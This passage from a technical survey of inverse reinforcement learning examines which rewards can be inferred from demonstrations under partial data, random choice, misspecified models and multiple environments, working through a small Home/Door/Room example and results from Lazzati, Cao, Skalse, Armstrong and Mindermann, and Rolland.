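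Even the new set can be impossible to learn. Suppose nobody has recorded what happens when an agent leaves Home, so going might lead to Door or straight back to Home. Consider a reward that pays 1 for staying, 1.5 for going and nothing for anything else. If going leads to Door, it is worth 1.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.6, so staying is optimal and the reward fits. If going leads back to Home, the agent could collect 1.5 forever, which is worth 15, so the reward doesn't fit. Recordings of an agent staying at Home are identical in both cases, so they can't show whether the reward fits.

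Lazzati and colleagues prove this. Given the same data, an algorithm that could learn the feasible set would have to return an answer close to the first world's set more than half the time and an answer close to the second world's set more than half the time. If "close" is defined strictly enough, no answer is close to both, so this is impossible. The proof holds even if the learner is told the demonstrator's complete policy. It does not apply when the gap in the data concerns only unreachable states, because rewards there are arbitrary in any case.

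Lazzati and colleagues therefore aim to learn two other sets. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that fit in every world consistent with the data, and the super-feasible set contains those that fit in at least one. The true feasible set lies between them. They prove that these are the tightest inner and outer bounds that anyone can learn from such data. A reward of 1.5 for going is in the super-feasible set but not in the sub-feasible one.

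If the map is unknown, the ceiling on Room's reward either falls or disappears, depending on whether the reward must fit every possible world or at least one. The original rewards still apply, with no reward for going. A reward that fits every possible world must fit one where going leads directly into Room, so Room's reward can be at most 1.11 per step instead of 1.235. If the reward only has to fit at least one possible world, Room's reward can be any amount, because going might lead back to Home and never reach Room.

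The older definition does worse under this treatment. The observer doesn't know what the demonstrator would do in an unvisited state, so a reward that certainly fits has to make every action there equally good, wherever those actions might lead. Lazzati and colleagues show that if at least one state is missing from the data at every step, the rewards that certainly fit are almost constant, so they can't describe a goal. After the first step, they give the same reward to all the demonstrator's actions and all actions in the missing states, and no more than that to any other action.

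### When the demonstrator's record is the only data

The new definition has a serious limitation of its own, which Lazzati and colleagues present under the heading "A Bitter Lesson". Suppose the demonstrator is deterministic and the observer has no trajectories but its own. Then every reward in the sub-feasible set satisfies

$$r(s,\text{demonstrator's action})\;\ge\;r(s,a)\qquad\text{for every visited } s \text{ and every } a.$$

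Nobody has seen where the other actions lead, so an untaken action might lead to exactly the same next states as the demonstrator's. If it does, the two actions have the same future, and the demonstrator's choice is optimal only if its immediate reward is at least as high as the other's.

This excludes any reward that involves giving something up now to get more later. Consider a different demonstrator that walks from Home through Door into Room and remains there, because Room pays 5 per step. By leaving Home, it gives up the 1 it would have got for staying. An observer who has never seen an agent stay at Home must allow that choosing to stay might also move the agent to Door. If so, the demonstrator could have collected the 1 and reached Room just as soon, so leaving would be a mistake under its true reward. The true reward is therefore not among those the observer can be sure of.

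One reward that always qualifies assigns 0 to the demonstrator's actions and −1 to all others. An agent trained on it copies the demonstrator in visited states and has no guidance anywhere else. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that IRL in this setting is close to behavioural cloning (fitting a policy directly to the recorded actions) and inherits its limitations. This conclusion applies to rewards that are certain to qualify. An observer willing to assume a transition model can still choose a richer reward from the super-feasible set, but the justification for that choice is then the assumed model rather than the record.

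The remedy is to find out where an untaken action leads. If its next-state probabilities differ from those of the demonstrator's action, at least one certainly feasible reward assigns a higher value to the untaken action. For example, once the observer has seen that staying leaves an agent at Home, there is a certainly feasible reward under which the demonstrator gives up immediate reward by walking. The demonstrator's own reward may still not be among the certainly feasible ones.

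### Checking a candidate reward

Lazzati and colleagues give two algorithms for working with these sets. Both use the demonstrator's trajectories and a second batch collected by a behavioural policy. This policy may explore more widely than the demonstrator, but it must sometimes take the demonstrator's actions in the states the demonstrator visits.

The simpler algorithm, IRLO (Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Offline data), lists the states where the demonstrator appears and the action it takes in each. It then estimates the transition probabilities by counting next states in the second batch, and leaves the transitions for unseen state-action pairs unconstrained. The two sets contain infinitely many rewards, so a program can't list them all, but it can check one candidate at a time by computing the highest and lowest Q-values that each action could have across all the transition models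 that fit these estimates.

With limited data, IRLO's estimated inner set may include rewards that don't belong in the true feasible set. PIRLO, the pessimistic version, accounts for this by also considering transition models within a margin of error of the estimates. This shrinks the inner set and enlarges the outer one, so with high probability the true feasible set lies between them. A candidate reward then either fits, doesn't fit, or can't be classified from the data. Lazzati and colleagues tried this check on recorded highway driving, using human-interpretable rewards.

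The extra safety is expensive. The bound on the number of behavioural trajectories gains a term of order

$$\frac{H^6}{\rho\,\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for the number of states visited. Here $H$ is the number of steps, $\varepsilon$ the permitted error, and $\rho$ the probability with which the behavioural policy produces the rarest of the demonstrator's state-action pairs. Doubling the length of the task multiplies this term by 64. More data narrow the margins of error, but the gap between the inner and outer sets remains for as long as some relevant action goes untried.

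### Pessimism about the reward itself

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, keep the older requirement that the demonstrator be optimal in every state, including states that no policy could visit. Their algorithm estimates the formula that turns a value function $V$ and a set of slacks into a reward, rather than estimating the feasible set directly. It then subtracts a penalty from the reward, with a larger penalty where data are scarcer. For a state-action pair that never appears in the data, the penalty is proportional to the length of the task.

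They also measure error differently, as an average over the states that a chosen policy visits. If that policy is the demonstrator's own, errors at Door and in Room don't count. The demonstrator's trajectories are then enough by themselves, and the number required grows with the cube of the task length and with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

A low estimate is useful for planning. Suppose the estimate $\hat r$ never exceeds the reward $r$, the two agree to within $\varepsilon$ on the total that the demonstrator's policy $\pi_E$ collects, and training on $\hat r$ produces a policy $\hat\pi$ within $\varepsilon'$ of the best. Then

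$$J(\hat\pi;r)\;\ge\;J(\hat\pi;\hat r)\;\ge\;J(\pi_E;\hat r)-\varepsilon'\;\ge\;J(\pi_E;r)-\varepsilon-\varepsilon'.$$

The first step holds because $\hat r$ never exceeds the true reward, the second because $\hat\pi$ is nearly optimal for $\hat r$, and the third because the two rewards nearly agree along the demonstrator's path. An agent trained this way may score poorly under $\hat r$ in states the data don't cover, but overestimated rewards can't lead it there.

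The guarantee is limited for unvisited states because it compares the estimate with the reward that the same $V$ and slacks would produce under the true transition model, and the learner does not know which $V$ and slacks belong to the demonstrator. If Room is worth −10,000 to the demonstrator and the learner has picked a $V$ that makes it worth 12, the penalty lowers a reward built from the wrong $V$. Lazzati and colleagues separately object that learning the older feasible set is unrealistic unless the data cover the whole space. With partial coverage, the method of Zhao and colleagues makes the demonstrator only approximately optimal, and only if the behavioural policy is close enough to the demonstrator's. Yet the reward of 0 and −1 makes the demonstrator exactly optimal without any exploration. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn which rewards fit, but it has less force if the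 aim is to train an agent that performs nearly as well as the demonstrator.

### Degrees of fit

A feasible set treats a reward that narrowly fails in the same way as one that fails completely. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, replace this division with a measure of how far the demonstrator falls short under a candidate reward:

$$\Delta(r)=\max_{\pi}J(\pi;r)-J(\pi_E;r).$$

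In their example, a person chooses a muffin over a cake and a soup. One candidate reward function gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another differs only in giving the muffin 0. Neither is feasible, because the cake has a higher reward than the muffin under both. But the muffin falls short of the cake by only 0.01 under the first and by 1 under the second, so the first describes the person's choice better.

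In the Home example, the demonstrator falls short of optimal by 0.53 if the reward in Room is 1.3 per step, and by 800 if it is 100. Rewards above the ceiling are therefore graded by how far they exceed it instead of all being ruled out, which suits human demonstrators, who are seldom exactly optimal. An observer who accepts a shortfall of up to 2 will put the ceiling for Room at 1.48 per step. Below the original ceiling, the shortfall is zero for every candidate, so it can't show whether the agent prefers left or right. The shortfall also depends on the scale of the rewards, which the 2025 paper restricts to between −1 and 1, and it is still zero for a reward function that is zero everywhere.

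The main reason for the graded measure was to handle large state spaces. Suppose a one-step task has two actions. In every state, the first gives the same unknown reward $\theta$ between −1 and 1, and the second gives zero. If the demonstrator takes the first action everywhere, any $\theta$ from 0 to 1 fits. If it takes the second action in one state and the first everywhere else, only $\theta=0$ fits. A learner who wants the feasible set therefore has to check every state, even when the reward is known to be this simple. Under the graded measure, one exceptional state among a million equally likely ones adds at most a millionth to the shortfall, so the learner can miss it with little effect on the result.

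Using this measure, Lazzati and colleagues develop an algorithm for exploring large environments. The amount of data it needs depends on the number of features describing the environment, not on the number of states. For fixed data with incomplete coverage, they develop "robust" versions of the measure, analogous to the inner and outer sets, but only for environments small enough to list every state.

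### The case for ignoring unvisited states

Lazzati and colleagues justify their definition of the feasible set with a reasonable argument that none of this ambiguity matters. Suppose an engineer infers a compatible reward and trains a new agent on it. The demonstrator's behaviour is optimal under that reward, so the new agent behaves in the same way and stays at Home. Its policy at Door and Room may be quite different from the demonstrator's, but it never reaches those states. The comparison of data sources by Skalse and colleagues supports this view for a fixed environment.

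The argument holds only if the new agent has the same transition model, since the ceilings depend on how long it takes to reach Room and what happens on the way. The starting states must also be the same, because an agent that starts in Room has to choose between left and right immediately. Finally, the optimisation must be exact. If the inferred reward in Room is 1.2 per step, heading there has a value of 9.72, less than 3% below the value of staying, so an approximate training method could easily settle on it. If the true reward in Room is −1,000 per step, that small error lowers the agent's true return by more than 8,000.

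The feasible set of Lazzati and colleagues includes rewards that make leaving exactly as good as staying, such as the zero reward. An agent trained on such a reward can be optimal and still walk into Room. Skalse and colleagues rule out these ties with a stricter assumption, that the demonstrator takes every optimal action.

When all the conditions hold, the trained agent does what the demonstrator did, which an engineer could also have achieved by copying the recorded actions. The argument for ignoring unvisited states doesn't apply when the goal is to predict what the demonstrator would do in Room or to use its reward in a changed environment.

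## What random choices reveal about actions rarely or never taken

An exactly optimal demonstrator that stays at Home forever shows only that leaving is no better than staying. If the demonstrator instead sometimes takes worse actions, and takes them less often the worse they are, an observer can work out how much worse each action is by counting how often the demonstrator takes it. The observer then has equations where an optimal agent's behaviour provides only inequalities.

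### The entropy-regularised agent

Entropy measures how evenly a probability distribution is spread. In state $s$, a policy has entropy $H=-\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is 0 if the agent always does the same thing and 0.69 if it picks evenly between two actions. An entropy-regularised agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)+\lambda H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

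where the temperature $\lambda>0$ is the weight on randomness. Cao and colleagues explain that researchers add this term to encourage exploration, and because an ordinary optimal policy can jump from one action to another after a tiny change in the reward.

Let $V(s)$ be the most the agent can expect from $s$ onward, bonuses included, and let $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ as before. In state $s$ the agent chooses probabilities $m(a)$ to maximise

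$$\sum_a m(a)\big[Q(s,a)-\lambda\log m(a)\big].$$

At the maximum, the agent gains nothing by moving a little probability from one action to another, which requires the expression in brackets to be the same for every action. The sum is an average of these equal numbers, so each of them equals the maximum, $V(s)$. Solving for the probabilities gives

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

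The probabilities add up to 1, so $V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q(s,a)/\lambda)$. Every available action has some chance of being chosen, however bad it is. For any two actions $a$ and $b$,

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,b).$$

If an agent with a temperature of 0.5 takes one action ten times as often as another, the two actions' Q-values differ by 0.5 × ln 10 ≈ 1.15. The difference $Q-V$ again measures how good an action is, but $V$ now includes the bonus for the present choice, so $Q-V$ is negative even for the best action.

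### From frequencies to rewards

Cao and colleagues use this formula to find every reward that fits a given policy. Take any policy that gives each action positive probability, and any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward function makes that policy the agent's best one and $v$ its value function:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')+v(s).$$

If $v$ is the value function, the policy formula rearranges to this expression, so no other reward will do. It remains to check that an agent with this reward really has the value function $v$. Adding the discounted future value to the reward gives $v(s)+\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$. Putting this into the formula for $V$ in place of $Q$ gives

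$$\lambda\log\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{v(s)/\lambda}=v(s),$$

so $v$ solves the equation that defines the value function.

To rule out a second solution $V$, let $g(s)=(V(s)-v(s))/\lambda$. The two equations together give

$$e^{g(s)}=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\exp\Big(\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,g(s')\Big).$$

The right side is an average of terms no larger than $e^{\gamma\max g}$, so in the state where $g$ is largest, $\max g\le\gamma\max g$. Since $\gamma<1$, the maximum can't be positive. By the same argument the minimum can't be negative, so $g$ is zero everywhere.

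The formula for optimal demonstrators from Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues has the same form, but its last term is a slack that can be any non-negative number for an untaken action. Here the slack is $-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which the observer can measure. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, there are $nk$ unknown rewards. The policy provides $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one value of $v$ for each state.

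In the Home example, suppose the temperature is 0.5, left has a reward of 0.5 per step, right has a reward of 0, and the other rewards are unchanged. An observer who knows the map, the discount factor, the temperature and the agent's probabilities must infer six rewards. The probabilities give three log-odds (logs of the ratio of two probabilities): 3.82 for staying over going, 6.38 for turning back over opening the door, and 1 for left over right. The last two columns of the table show rewards that produce exactly the same behaviour as the true ones.

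| Action | Probability | True reward | Reward if every state has value 0 | Reward if Room has value 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stay | 97.9% | 1 | −0.01 | 1 |
| go | 2.1% | 0 | −1.92 | 0 |
| back | 99.83% | 0 | −0.001 | 0 |
| open | 0.17% | 0 | −3.19 | −894.1 |
| left | 73.1% | 0.5 | −0.16 | 99.84 |
| right | 26.9% | 0 | −0.66 | 99.34 |

The reward for left is 0.5 higher than for right in all three reward columns. Both actions lead back to Room, so the unknown value of Room cancels. The observer can therefore learn which action the agent prefers in Room and by how much, which is impossible from the record of an optimal agent at Home. But the observer still can't tell how good Room is compared with Home.

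The column where all values are zero describes an agent that never looks ahead, because each reward already includes the action's future consequences. Cao and colleagues point out that maximum-entropy IRL, a widely used family of methods, makes a similar assumption, that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of its reward. Because $v$ can be chosen freely, such a method can match the demonstrator's behavior perfectly in the original environment and still produce rewards that mix an action's immediate reward with its future consequences.

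Any two rewards that fit the same policy differ by potential shaping, with the difference between their value functions as the potential. Skalse and colleagues prove the same for a similar agent, the Boltzmann-rational agent, which chooses actions with probability proportional to $\exp(Q/\lambda)$, where $Q$ is the ordinary optimal Q-function. This agent chooses its current action at random but evaluates actions as if all its later choices would be optimal. In both cases, observing the agent in a suitable second environment can remove most of the remaining ambiguity about the reward.

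### Which states the observer eventually sees

Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows the policy in every state. The observer can learn it from one endless trajectory if the agent can get from any state to any other, because the agent then returns to every state infinitely often.

The Home example fails this condition because nothing leads out of Room. With the probabilities in the table, the demonstrator spends about 28,000 steps at Home and Door on average before it enters Room, and then never returns. The observer would get unlimited data on left and right but only about 590 visits to Door, and the agent would open the door on exactly one of them. To measure the probability of opening, the observer needs many separate trajectories that start at Home.

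Skalse and colleagues show that, in this case, the distribution of the agent's trajectories determines the reward up to potential shaping and arbitrary changes to transitions that the agent cannot reach. If rewards may depend on the next state, the observer also can't detect changes that leave the average reward for each action the same. The observer can recover the policy in any reachable state by selecting the trajectories that begin with a particular route to that state and counting what the agent does next. Rewards in unreachable states don't affect the policy in reachable ones.

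Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend the result to continuous states and actions, for tasks of fixed length with bounded rewards. Suppose someone adds a function $h$ to the reward. The trajectories keep the same distribution exactly when $h$ is the sum of a potential-shaping term and a term that is zero on every pair the agent encounters, except with probability zero. To prove this, they compare the policies before and after the change. If the two agree, the logarithm of their ratio is zero, and so

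$$h_t(s,a)=\psi_t(s)-\mathbb{E}\big[\psi_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big]$$

wherever the agent goes, where $\psi_t$ is the change in the value function at step $t$. This is potential shaping with $-\psi$ as the potential. Conversely, shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, just as it does for an optimal agent.

When actions are continuous, the allowance for probability zero matters even in reachable states. A driver has zero probability of turning the wheel by exactly 10 degrees, so changing the reward for that angle alone does not affect behaviour. The observer can still learn about the rewards for a range of angles around 10 degrees.

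Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that all entropy-regularised agents in the same environment have the same probability-zero events, whatever their rewards. If one such agent has zero probability of entering a state, so does every other, and the state's absence from the data is therefore no evidence about its reward. By contrast, if an optimal demonstrator could have entered Room and never did, that puts an upper bound on Room's value. With unlimited data, an entropy-regularised demonstrator visits every state it can reach, so the only unobserved states are the unreachable ones.

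### What 3,000 visits can show

That conclusion depends on having unlimited data. Suppose an observer has recorded 3,000 visits to Home and the agent stayed every time. By the earlier formula for pairs missing from a finite sample, the observer can be 95% confident that the probability $p$ of going to Door is below about 0.001. It follows that

$$Q(\text{Home},\text{go})-V(\text{Home})=\lambda\log p<\lambda\log 0.001\approx-6.9\lambda.$$

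An action's absence from the record sets only an upper limit on its advantage. Actions with advantages of −10λ and −10,000λ would both probably be missing. More data lower the limit slowly, by 2.3λ for each tenfold increase in visits. Lowering it to −13.8λ takes 3 million visits in which the action is never taken.

The result is close to that from an optimal demonstrator's record. Suppose the temperature is 0.1 and the observer again knows every reward except those for left and right. Staying is worth about 10, so going is worth at most 10 − 0.69 = 9.31. The value of Door is then at most 10.34, and the better action in Room has a reward of at most 1.15 per step, compared with a limit of 1.235 for an exactly optimal agent. The assumption of random choice lowers the upper bound a little, but until the agent goes to Door, the observer has no lower bound on Room's value and no evidence about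 whether the agent would go left or right.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that with $n$ trajectories, the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to $1/n$, without assuming that the demonstrator covers all states evenly. But their measure of error counts mistakes more heavily for features that affect the demonstrator's choices along its own trajectories. If a feature matters only in Room, and the agent is hardly ever in Room, a large mistake about that feature adds little to the measured error. Their theorem also requires every combination of features to have some effect on behaviour, and the number of trajectories it needs grows as the weakest effect gets smaller.

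### When the temperature is low or unknown

The observer's wait for a rare action depends mainly on the temperature. With the original rewards and a Room not worth entering, going to Door has an advantage of about −1.9, so the agent goes there with probability close to $e^{-1.9/\lambda}$. At a temperature of 0.5, this probability is about one visit in 47. At 0.1 it is one in 180 million, so an agent that makes one decision per second would leave Home about once every six years. At 0.05 it would leave about once in a billion years.

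In theory, an observer can use the log-odds to calculate exactly how much value the agent would lose by leaving, at any temperature above zero. In the limit of zero temperature, the agent always takes a best action, and Cao and colleagues note that very little can then be said about the reward. In practice, the observer runs out of time to collect enough data long before the temperature reaches that limit. For a competent demonstrator with a low temperature, the inequalities for optimal agents therefore describe what a real record contains better than the equations for random agents do.

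The calculations so far also assume that the observer knows the temperature. The policy depends only on the ratio $Q/\lambda$, so doubling both the rewards and the temperature leaves every probability unchanged. An agent may make few mistakes because the outcomes differ greatly in value to it or because its temperature is low. If the temperature is unknown, the data determine the reward only up to potential shaping and multiplication by a positive number.

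This extra freedom is harmless for many purposes. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ by shaping, positive scaling and redistribution among next states that leaves averages unchanged. Guessing the wrong temperature only rescales the inferred reward, so the observer still ranks policies correctly. The scale matters when the observer weighs the inferred reward against one from another source, such as a payment in money. It also matters if the temperature varies from state to state. Someone who chooses carefully at work and carelessly at home will appear to care more about work, because the observer is measuring the two sets of rewards in different units.

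### Actions that were never options

An entropy-regularised agent takes every action available to it, so an observer who relies on the model has to know which actions are available. Suppose someone has locked the way from Home to Door and the observer's map doesn't show it. After 3,000 visits to Home, the observer concludes that going to Door has an advantage below −6.9λ, and after 3 million, below −13.8λ. More data make the observer more confident that the agent dislikes going to Door, when it may not. The same happens if the agent doesn't know about Door or has never thought of leaving Home. Skalse and Abate cite 2021 work by Freedman, Shah and Dragan on this kind of mistake, called choice set misspecification.

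As the Q-value of an action falls, the probabilities of the other actions approach those of an agent that lacks the action. So an observer with a finite record of choices at Home can't tell whether the agent is unable to go or would hate to go. The two explanations predict different behaviour only if someone unlocks the way or tells the agent about it.

A good fit doesn't support the model either. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, any policy that gives every action positive probability perfectly fits some reward for every choice of $v$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes the same for Boltzmann-rational agents. An observer who places no restrictions on the reward therefore can't refute the model with choices from a single environment. There is other evidence against it, though. According to Skalse and Abate, researchers have found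 observable differences between human demonstrations and data generated from the standard models.

### Separating rewards from irrationality

If people don't choose as the model assumes, one could try to infer how they choose along with their rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone can't determine both. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ plus a planner $p$, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and errors. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with the observed policy $\pi$ when $p(R)=\pi$.

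For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function, some planner maps the reward to $\pi$. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the entire policy, including what the person would do in unvisited states, so observing more states and actions doesn't help. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help either. They also cite a result by Everitt and colleagues about a machine acting for someone whose reward is this uncertain. Whatever the machine does, there is a reward under which it falls short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

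Scientists often deal with too many compatible explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue that this preference leads to the wrong answer. Three simple pairs fit the optimal demonstrator that stays at Home, turns back at Door and goes left in Room:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere;
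- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for each of the demonstrator's actions and 0 for the rest;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with all the rewards in the previous pair made negative.

A short program can build each of these three pairs from the policy. Any compatible pair contains enough information to reproduce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy, and these three are close to that minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the pair a sensible person would choose is more complex, because it has to describe human biases in detail. Even if a preference for simplicity did lead to that pair, reversing both the planner and the reward would fit equally well at almost no extra length, because a person who pursues what they want behaves the same as a person who wants the opposite and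 consistently acts against it.

The compatibility result is a theorem, but the claims about simplicity are less secure because program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the sensible pair is the shortest in some contrived languages. They call their simplicity results semi-formal and assume a reasonable language.

One possible objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where a preference for simplicity has worked well. Physicists explain the world by laws together with initial conditions, and they too could put everything into one part and leave the other empty. The comparison does show that simplicity can be a good guide for predicting behaviour, and the shortest program that predicts a person may well contain something like their goals. But all the pairs above make the same predictions about the observed policy, so predicting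 it doesn't require knowing which pair is right. The choice matters a great deal when a machine is supposed to give the person what they want, and a short program doesn't indicate which part of it describes those wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs "normative assumptions", meaning assumptions about the reward or the planner that can't be learned from observation. They note that people often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so people must already share some normative assumptions. The standard models are normative assumptions too, because an observer who assumes that the demonstrator takes better actions more often rules out the reversed pair.

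### How wrong the model can be

A more modest approach is to accept that the model is wrong and ask how much harm the error does. In the doctoral thesis *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) argues that findings from psychology and models learned from data can reduce the errors but will never remove them all. Skalse and Abate suppose that the demonstrator turns its reward $R^\star$ into a policy $g(R^\star)$, while the learner assumes a different rule $f$. The learner then finds a reward $R_H$ for which $f(R_H)=g(R^\star)$. They call $f$ robust to this error if $R_H$ is always equivalent to $R^\star$, meaning that both have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order.

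If the demonstrator is even slightly suboptimal, a learner that assumes optimality cannot infer a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. The learner chooses a reward for which the observed policy is optimal, but that policy is not optimal for the true reward.

The Boltzmann-rational model is robust to more misspecification because a Boltzmann-rational agent takes its optimal actions most often in each state. As long as the real demonstrator does the same, the learner will find the right optimal policies, even if the demonstrator's other choices don't follow the exponential formula. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that this model and the entropy-regularised one are robust to any error in the temperature.

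The same paper proves that neither model is robust to even a tiny error in the discount factor. Suppose the agent in the table has a discount factor of 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.91 and happens to choose $v(\text{Room})=-1000$. The learner then infers a reward of about 916 for opening the door and about −90 per step in Room. The reward for opening the door roughly offsets the future loss at a discount factor of 0.91, but at 0.9 that loss counts for 100 less, so an agent trained on this reward walks straight from Home into Room. The demonstrator opened the door on only 0.17% of its visits to Door.

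A small error in the transition model can do similar damage when rewards depend on the next state. If two possible outcomes have rewards of a million and minus a million, the expected reward is zero when they are equally likely, but 2,000 when the first has probability 0.501.

These worst cases depend on the learner choosing extreme numbers. If the learner had used the agent's actual value for Room, about 6.6, the wrong discount factor would have changed the inferred reward for going left only from 0.5 to 0.43. Most algorithms are biased toward small rewards and so would avoid the extreme choice. That protection comes from the algorithm's bias, since the demonstrator's behaviour is equally compatible with $v(\text{Room})=-1000$.

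An error in the exponential formula is hardest to notice for rarely taken actions. Suppose a demonstrator nearly always takes its best action but takes each of two others by mistake once in a thousand times, regardless of the consequences. One mistake lowers its return by 4 and the other by 4,000. A learner that assumes a temperature of 0.5 will estimate that each lowers the return by about 3.5. It will still identify the best action, but if that action becomes unavailable, it will rate the other two equally.

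## Combining observations from several environments, discount rates or horizons

A demonstrator that chooses at random shows how much better one action is than another, but not why. Rearranging the policy formula for an entropy-regularised agent gives

$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}=\underbrace{r(s,a)-r(s,b)}_{\text{reward now}}+\underbrace{\gamma\sum_{s'}\big[p(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,b)\big]V(s')}_{\text{value later}}.$$

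In one environment, the observer can measure only the sum of present reward and future value. If an agent with the same rewards acts under a different transition model or discount factor, the present reward stays the same and the future value changes. Comparing observations from the two settings can then separate the two terms, provided the settings differ in the right way.

### When two settings are enough

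Cao and colleagues work out what "the right way" means. Take two environments with the same states and actions, with discount factors $\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$ and transition models $p$ and $\tilde p$. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all } s,a$$

holds only when at least one of the functions $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. The left side is a change to the reward that potential shaping hides in the first environment, and the right side is one that it hides in the second. The condition therefore rules out every change that is hidden in both, apart from adding a constant.

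Suppose the observer knows the policies of two entropy-regularised agents that share a reward and act in such a pair of environments. Cao and colleagues prove that either no reward fits both policies or the observer can identify the reward up to a constant. The proof starts from their formula for the reward in terms of a policy and a value function. Since both agents have the same reward, the two versions of the formula must agree:

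$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\tilde\pi(a\mid s)}=\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')-v(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde p(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde v(s')+\tilde v(s).$$

The observer knows the left side. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknown values. Any two solutions differ by a pair $(w,\tilde w)$ that satisfies the equation in the definition, so the values and the reward can differ only by constants.

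### A rank test

It is hard to check this condition directly, because it refers to every possible pair of functions. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an equivalent test that a computer can run. Write $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ for the transition matrices of action $a$ in the two environments, and $|S|$ for the number of states. The observer can identify the reward up to a constant exactly when

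$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=2|S|-1.$$

The matrix has $2|S|$ columns, one for each unknown value, and its rank is the number of independent constraints the equations place on those values. The rank can't reach $2|S|$, because adding a constant to every reward changes all the values without changing any of the choices. With three environments, the corresponding matrix needs rank $3|S|-1$.

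Two environments can differ and still fail the test. In the Home example, suppose going from Home leads straight into Room in a second environment, and the discount factor is 0.9 in both. The matrix then has rank 4 instead of the required 5. One undetectable change lowers the reward for going by 9, raises the reward for turning back by 10, and raises the rewards for opening the door, left and right by 1. This adds 10 to the values of both Door and Room. Going from Home leads to one of these states in each environment, so the added value, discounted to 9, cancels the lower reward.

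Environments generated at random pass the test more easily. Rolland and colleagues ran it with 100 random seeds on problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. They also recovered a reward up to a constant on a grid of 100 squares, where the agent sometimes moves to a random neighbouring square. To recover it, they needed only to change the chance of a random move from 0.4 to 0.2, or to change only the discount factor.

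If the transition matrices are estimates, a tiny error can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a margin of safety. The matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how close it is to failing the test, must exceed

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2|A|}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2),$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in each estimated transition matrix. To state such a bound, the observer needs data on every action in every state, or a map.

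### Variables the agent can't influence

Rolland and colleagues prove that if an environment has an exogenous variable, some ambiguity remains no matter how many settings the observer combines. An exogenous variable is one that changes independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. In a version of the Home example where each day is rainy or dry, the agent may love rain or hate it, but its actions don't affect the chance of rain, so adding 100 to every reward on rainy days changes none of its choices. Unlimited data from rainy days wouldn't reveal how much the agent values rain, and neither would watching similar agents in wetter climates, because they can't influence the weather either.

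Experiments by Rolland and colleagues show that the reward can remain ambiguous even after observing several agents. In a 400-state grid with changing wind, observing more agents under different wind patterns narrowed the set of possible rewards, but only up to four agents. Rolland and colleagues suspect that this number depends on how many directions the wind can take.

They also tested a model of a company that decides how much to invest, with 20 levels of capital and 20 levels of productivity. Productivity varies independently of the company's decisions. Two settings with different productivity volatility gave a rank of 552, but identification requires 799. That leaves 248 independent changes to the values that the observer can't detect, instead of one. A separate bonus for each level of productivity accounts for only 20 of them. Investment also changed capital in the same way in both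 settings, so potential shaping based on capital alone was undetectable in both.

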